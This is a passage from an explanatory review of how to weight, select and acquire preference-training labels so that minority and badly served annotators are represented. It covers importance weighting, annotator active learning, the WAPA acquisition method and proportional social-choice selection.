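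Large neural networks may also gradually stop responding to the weights. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that the effect of example weights faded as networks continued to train without regularisation, which is any technique that limits how closely a network fits its data. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explained this mathematically. A large enough network can fit every training label, then reduce the loss on all of them by becoming more confident, without changing any of its answers. The weights affect how quickly training reaches a solution more than which solution it reaches.

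Several conditions keep the weights effective. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that penalising large parameters and using batch normalisation each partly restore the weights' effect, and it also discusses stopping training early. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites a finding that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. It studies a case where weights can still help, in which only a network's last layer is retrained, using more examples than the layer has adjustable parameters.

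Weighting training data had clear effects in two recent experiments with language models. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a method that selects and weights examples of computer code. Without the weights, the average score on programming tests fell from 52.3% to 48.0% in one comparison and from 51.7% to 49.8% in another. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) used texts that contained between 0.9% and 15% new information, with the rest being standard wording. Rebalancing the two raised a score for learning the new information to about 0.95, compared with 0.91 for a method that performed much like ordinary training. Putting nearly all the weight on the new information raised the score to 0.97 but almost completely suppressed the standard wording.

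The groups in both experiments were kinds of content, not people. Preference training usually makes only a few passes through the data, which should help weights keep their effect. A developer would have to test this by training with and without the weights.

Changing which examples a model trains on is often safer than reweighting them. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which reviews methods for unbalanced data, describes a study where removing majority examples reduced minority error in large networks, while giving the minority more weight failed. Balanced subsets of Waterbirds had a similar effect, but balancing did not help with the text datasets in the same study.

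### Choosing which annotators to ask

A developer can decide who should judge each item before labelling begins. In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) trained a hate-speech classifier with a separate output for each annotator and used its uncertainty to decide which labels to obtain next. When predicting the majority's verdict, one version trained on about 30% of the labels scored 94% as high as with full training. The method requires a record of which annotator gave each label, and the annotators have to remain available.

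Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, aimed more directly at minority opinions. Their method picks one annotator for each item. One strategy picks the person who has most often used the rarest label so far. Another picks the person whose previous items were least like the new one, and a third picks the person whose past items and labels differ most from those of the other available annotators.

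They simulated this on the DICES safety ratings, where each conversation has about 73 ratings to choose from. The table shows how well a small language model then predicted those ratings. The F1 score measures accuracy, so higher is better. The distance is the gap between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better.

| Annotators chosen | F1, worst-served tenth | Distance, worst-served tenth | Distance, all ratings combined |
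|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12.3 | 0.479 | 0.105 |
| Random | 16.7 | 0.453 | 0.100 |
| Least familiar with similar items | 18.4 | 0.447 | 0.098 |
| Most different from other annotators | 16.9 | 0.370 | 0.142 |

The three selective methods used 30 to 38% fewer ratings than training on everyone's ratings. Picking the most unusual annotators gave the smallest distance for the worst-served tenth but the largest for the ratings as a whole. By the end, the ratings collected this way reflected the true level of disagreement on only 17% of conversations, compared with 64% for random choice.

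The approach needs a large and varied pool of annotators. The choice of annotator made little difference on two other datasets, which had only three or four labels per item. On one hate-speech task, every method had an F1 score of zero for the worst-served tenth of annotators. Van der Meer and colleagues also warn that collecting all kinds of labels equally can make a model too sensitive to very small minorities or to noise.

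### Buying labels for the people a model misjudges

*Who Should We Listen to More?*, by Ding, Gao and colleagues, applies a similar idea to preference pairs. A language model first estimates how likely each person is to prefer each response. The developer then uses a method called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA) to choose which pairs to buy real labels for, and keeps the model's estimates for the rest.

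WAPA measures how accurate each person's labels are. If the model gives an 80% probability to the response that a person really prefers, the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. If it gives only 20%, the error is 0.64. A bought label has no error. A person's utility, *U*, is 1 minus their average error. WAPA chooses labels to maximise the sum over all people of

*w*<sub>*i*</sub>(*U*<sub>*i*</sub> + ε)<sup>ρ</sup>/ρ

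where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the importance the developer assigns to person *i*, and ε is a constant, set at 0.5 in the main tests. The setting ρ determines how much priority badly served people get. When ρ is 1, an improvement counts equally whoever receives it. When ρ is −5, a small improvement for someone with a utility of 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.87.

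The developer can't know the errors before buying the labels, so WAPA estimates them from the average prediction of three other language models. Suppose the first model gives response A a 90% probability and the other three average 30%. The expected squared error is 0.57, so the label is well worth buying. If all four models give 50%, the expected error is only 0.25. Selection by uncertainty would put the second label first because it depends only on the first model's uncertainty. It can therefore miss people with unusual preferences, whose choices a model may predict confidently but wrongly.

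The table shows results for a collection of 77 people from Africa, each with 612 pairs, when the developer buys 20% of the labels. Utilities are out of 100, and the importance weights are equal.

| Labels bought | Average person | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.87 | 77.05 |
| Random | 85.53 | 81.81 |
| Most uncertain | 86.75 | 81.83 |
| WAPA | 90.38 | 87.53 |
| Best possible choice for the average | 96.75 | 94.61 |

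Selecting pairs by uncertainty beat random selection by 1.2 points on average but barely improved on it for the worst-served tenth. WAPA improved both figures. However, the 77 people are synthetic personas, and language models made their "real" labels. Unselected pairs also stay in the data with their AI labels, so the experiment shows who receives accurate labels, not what a group loses when a developer drops its pairs.

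A further test used real answers from 3,130 people in four regions of the United States, but they were answering multiple-choice survey questions rather than choosing between preference pairs. In three regions, selection by uncertainty left the worst-served tenth worse off than random selection did. WAPA raised their utility by 3.1 to 4.0 points compared with random selection.

The method can also favour a chosen group at other people's expense. When Ding and colleagues doubled the importance of a random tenth of the personas, with ρ at 1, that group's utility rose by 9 to 10 points and it received over a third of the labels. In the African collection, a third of the budget would cover about 73% of the target group's labels and leave enough for only 15% of everyone else's. Results were worse both on average and for the worst-served tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 reduced these losses but also the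 target group's gain.

The advantage shrinks once a model trains on the labels. For the African collection, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with DPO and tested how well it predicted the same personas' choices on new pairs. With AI labels only, the worst-served tenth had a utility of 78.4. This rose to 79.6 when a random fifth of the real labels were bought, to 81.2 with WAPA, and to 81.8 with all the real labels. With Llama-3.1-8B, WAPA closed only about 30% of the average gap between AI labels and real ones.

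Extra labels for the target group did not reliably help that group after training. In both collections tested, doubling the group's importance with ρ at 1 lowered the trained model's utility for the group by 0.1 points. That drop may be chance, but there was no sign of the 9 to 10 point gain seen in the labels. WAPA also requires computation beyond the labeling itself, because the three other models processed about 510 million tokens, or pieces of text, to make their predictions for the six collections of personas.

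### Representation without demographic labels

Voting theory can guarantee representation for groups that nobody has named in advance. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) study chatbots that consult simulated people before answering a contentious question. The aim is for a small number of simulated replies to represent the whole population. If *k* replies are chosen to represent *n* people, any *n*/*k* people who value the same reply have a claim to one of the *k*, and a group twice as large has a claim to two.

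Their selection method gives each person an equal budget to spend on replies. With 1,000 people and ten places, each person starts with one unit, and each place costs 100. People at first support only the replies they value most, then gradually support ones they value less. A reply wins a place as soon as its supporters have 100 units left between them, which they spend on it. If 900 people want secular replies to a bereaved user and 100 want religious ones, the secular group can pay for nine places and the religious group for one.

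With only 60 religious people, no place is certain to go to a religious reply. The 940 others have enough units to fill nine places, with 40 left over. The last place goes to the first reply that people on both sides will accept. A group below the threshold may get a compromise, but it is not guaranteed a reply of its own. Even above the threshold, the guarantee is limited, because a selected reply can count as representing a group if just one member values it highly enough.

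Kraiczy and colleagues choose simulated people when a user asks a question. They do not select training data, but a developer could use the same rule to choose annotators. If 50 places are available for 1,000 annotators, a group with shared preferences needs at least 20 people to qualify for representation, so a 2% group just qualifies. A random draw of 50 would miss that group about 36% of the time. With 40 places, the threshold rises to 25 people and the group no longer qualifies.

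The rule needs no demographic labels, but it requires an estimate of how much each person values each response. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes reward models that represent each person as a mixture of a few shared reward functions, and cites a finding that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's mixture. But developers learn the shared functions from pooled data. If a small group's taste was too rare to shape any of these functions, no mixture can express it, and the rule will miss the group.

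### What is a small group owed?

One view is that a group should have the same share of the data as of the population. Xu, Santosh and Plank want the pool of annotators to reflect the diversity of the people a model will serve, and proportional guarantees follow the same principle. Proportional shares treat everyone equally and give nobody a reason to argue for being counted as a special group. But a group that makes up 2% of the population would get only 100 of 5,000 pairs, spread over every subject in the dataset.

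Another view is that each group is owed enough data for a model to learn what its members prefer. Measuring one preference to within 5 percentage points takes nearly 400 independent labels. If each group had a minimum of 400, a group with a 2% share would get 8% of the 5,000 pairs, and twelve groups would fill 4,800 of them. Someone would then have to decide which groups qualify. But Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the average can leave a group below its minimum even when the budget could meet every group's minimum, so a developer who wants minimums has to build them in.

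Van der Meer and colleagues instead draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a fair society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. This directs effort to people the model serves badly, whatever their background. But careless annotators are also hard to predict, so they can look badly served. Who is worst off can also change. In one of Ding and colleagues' tests, WAPA favoured the tenth of personas whose labels seemed least accurate at the start. Compared with equal treatment, their utility was 3.3 to 3.8 points higher, but the utility of the worst-off tenth at the end was 0.2 to 0.6 points lower.

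A developer can resolve part of this dispute by deciding separately how much data to keep and how much influence to give it. As in a weighted survey, the developer could keep 400 pairs from the group but give them the weight of 100 where everybody must receive the same answer. Where a prompt shows what the user wants, the extra pairs can help the model answer that user well without making answers much worse for anyone else. However, if the effect of the weights fades in a large network, the group will have more influence than the developer planned.

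These principles do not settle whether every preference deserves protection. Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that developers should preserve human disagreement for its own sake, not only because it makes models better, but they exclude errors such as a misread instruction. There are also sincere preferences that a model should not follow, such as a preference for answers that help a stalker find a victim. A small-group quota does not distinguish that preference from a taste for religious language.

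A developer can at least exclude such preferences openly, by putting them in their own stratum with a quota of zero and stating the reason. If a score removes them along with other unusual labels, there is no explicit decision for anyone to challenge. The excluded pairs may also be worth storing. Freedman points out that an AI system aligned with the values of 1956 would seem repressive today, and today's majority may be wrong about some things too. Xu, Santosh and Plank give the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling but keep the dissenting judges' opinions on record.
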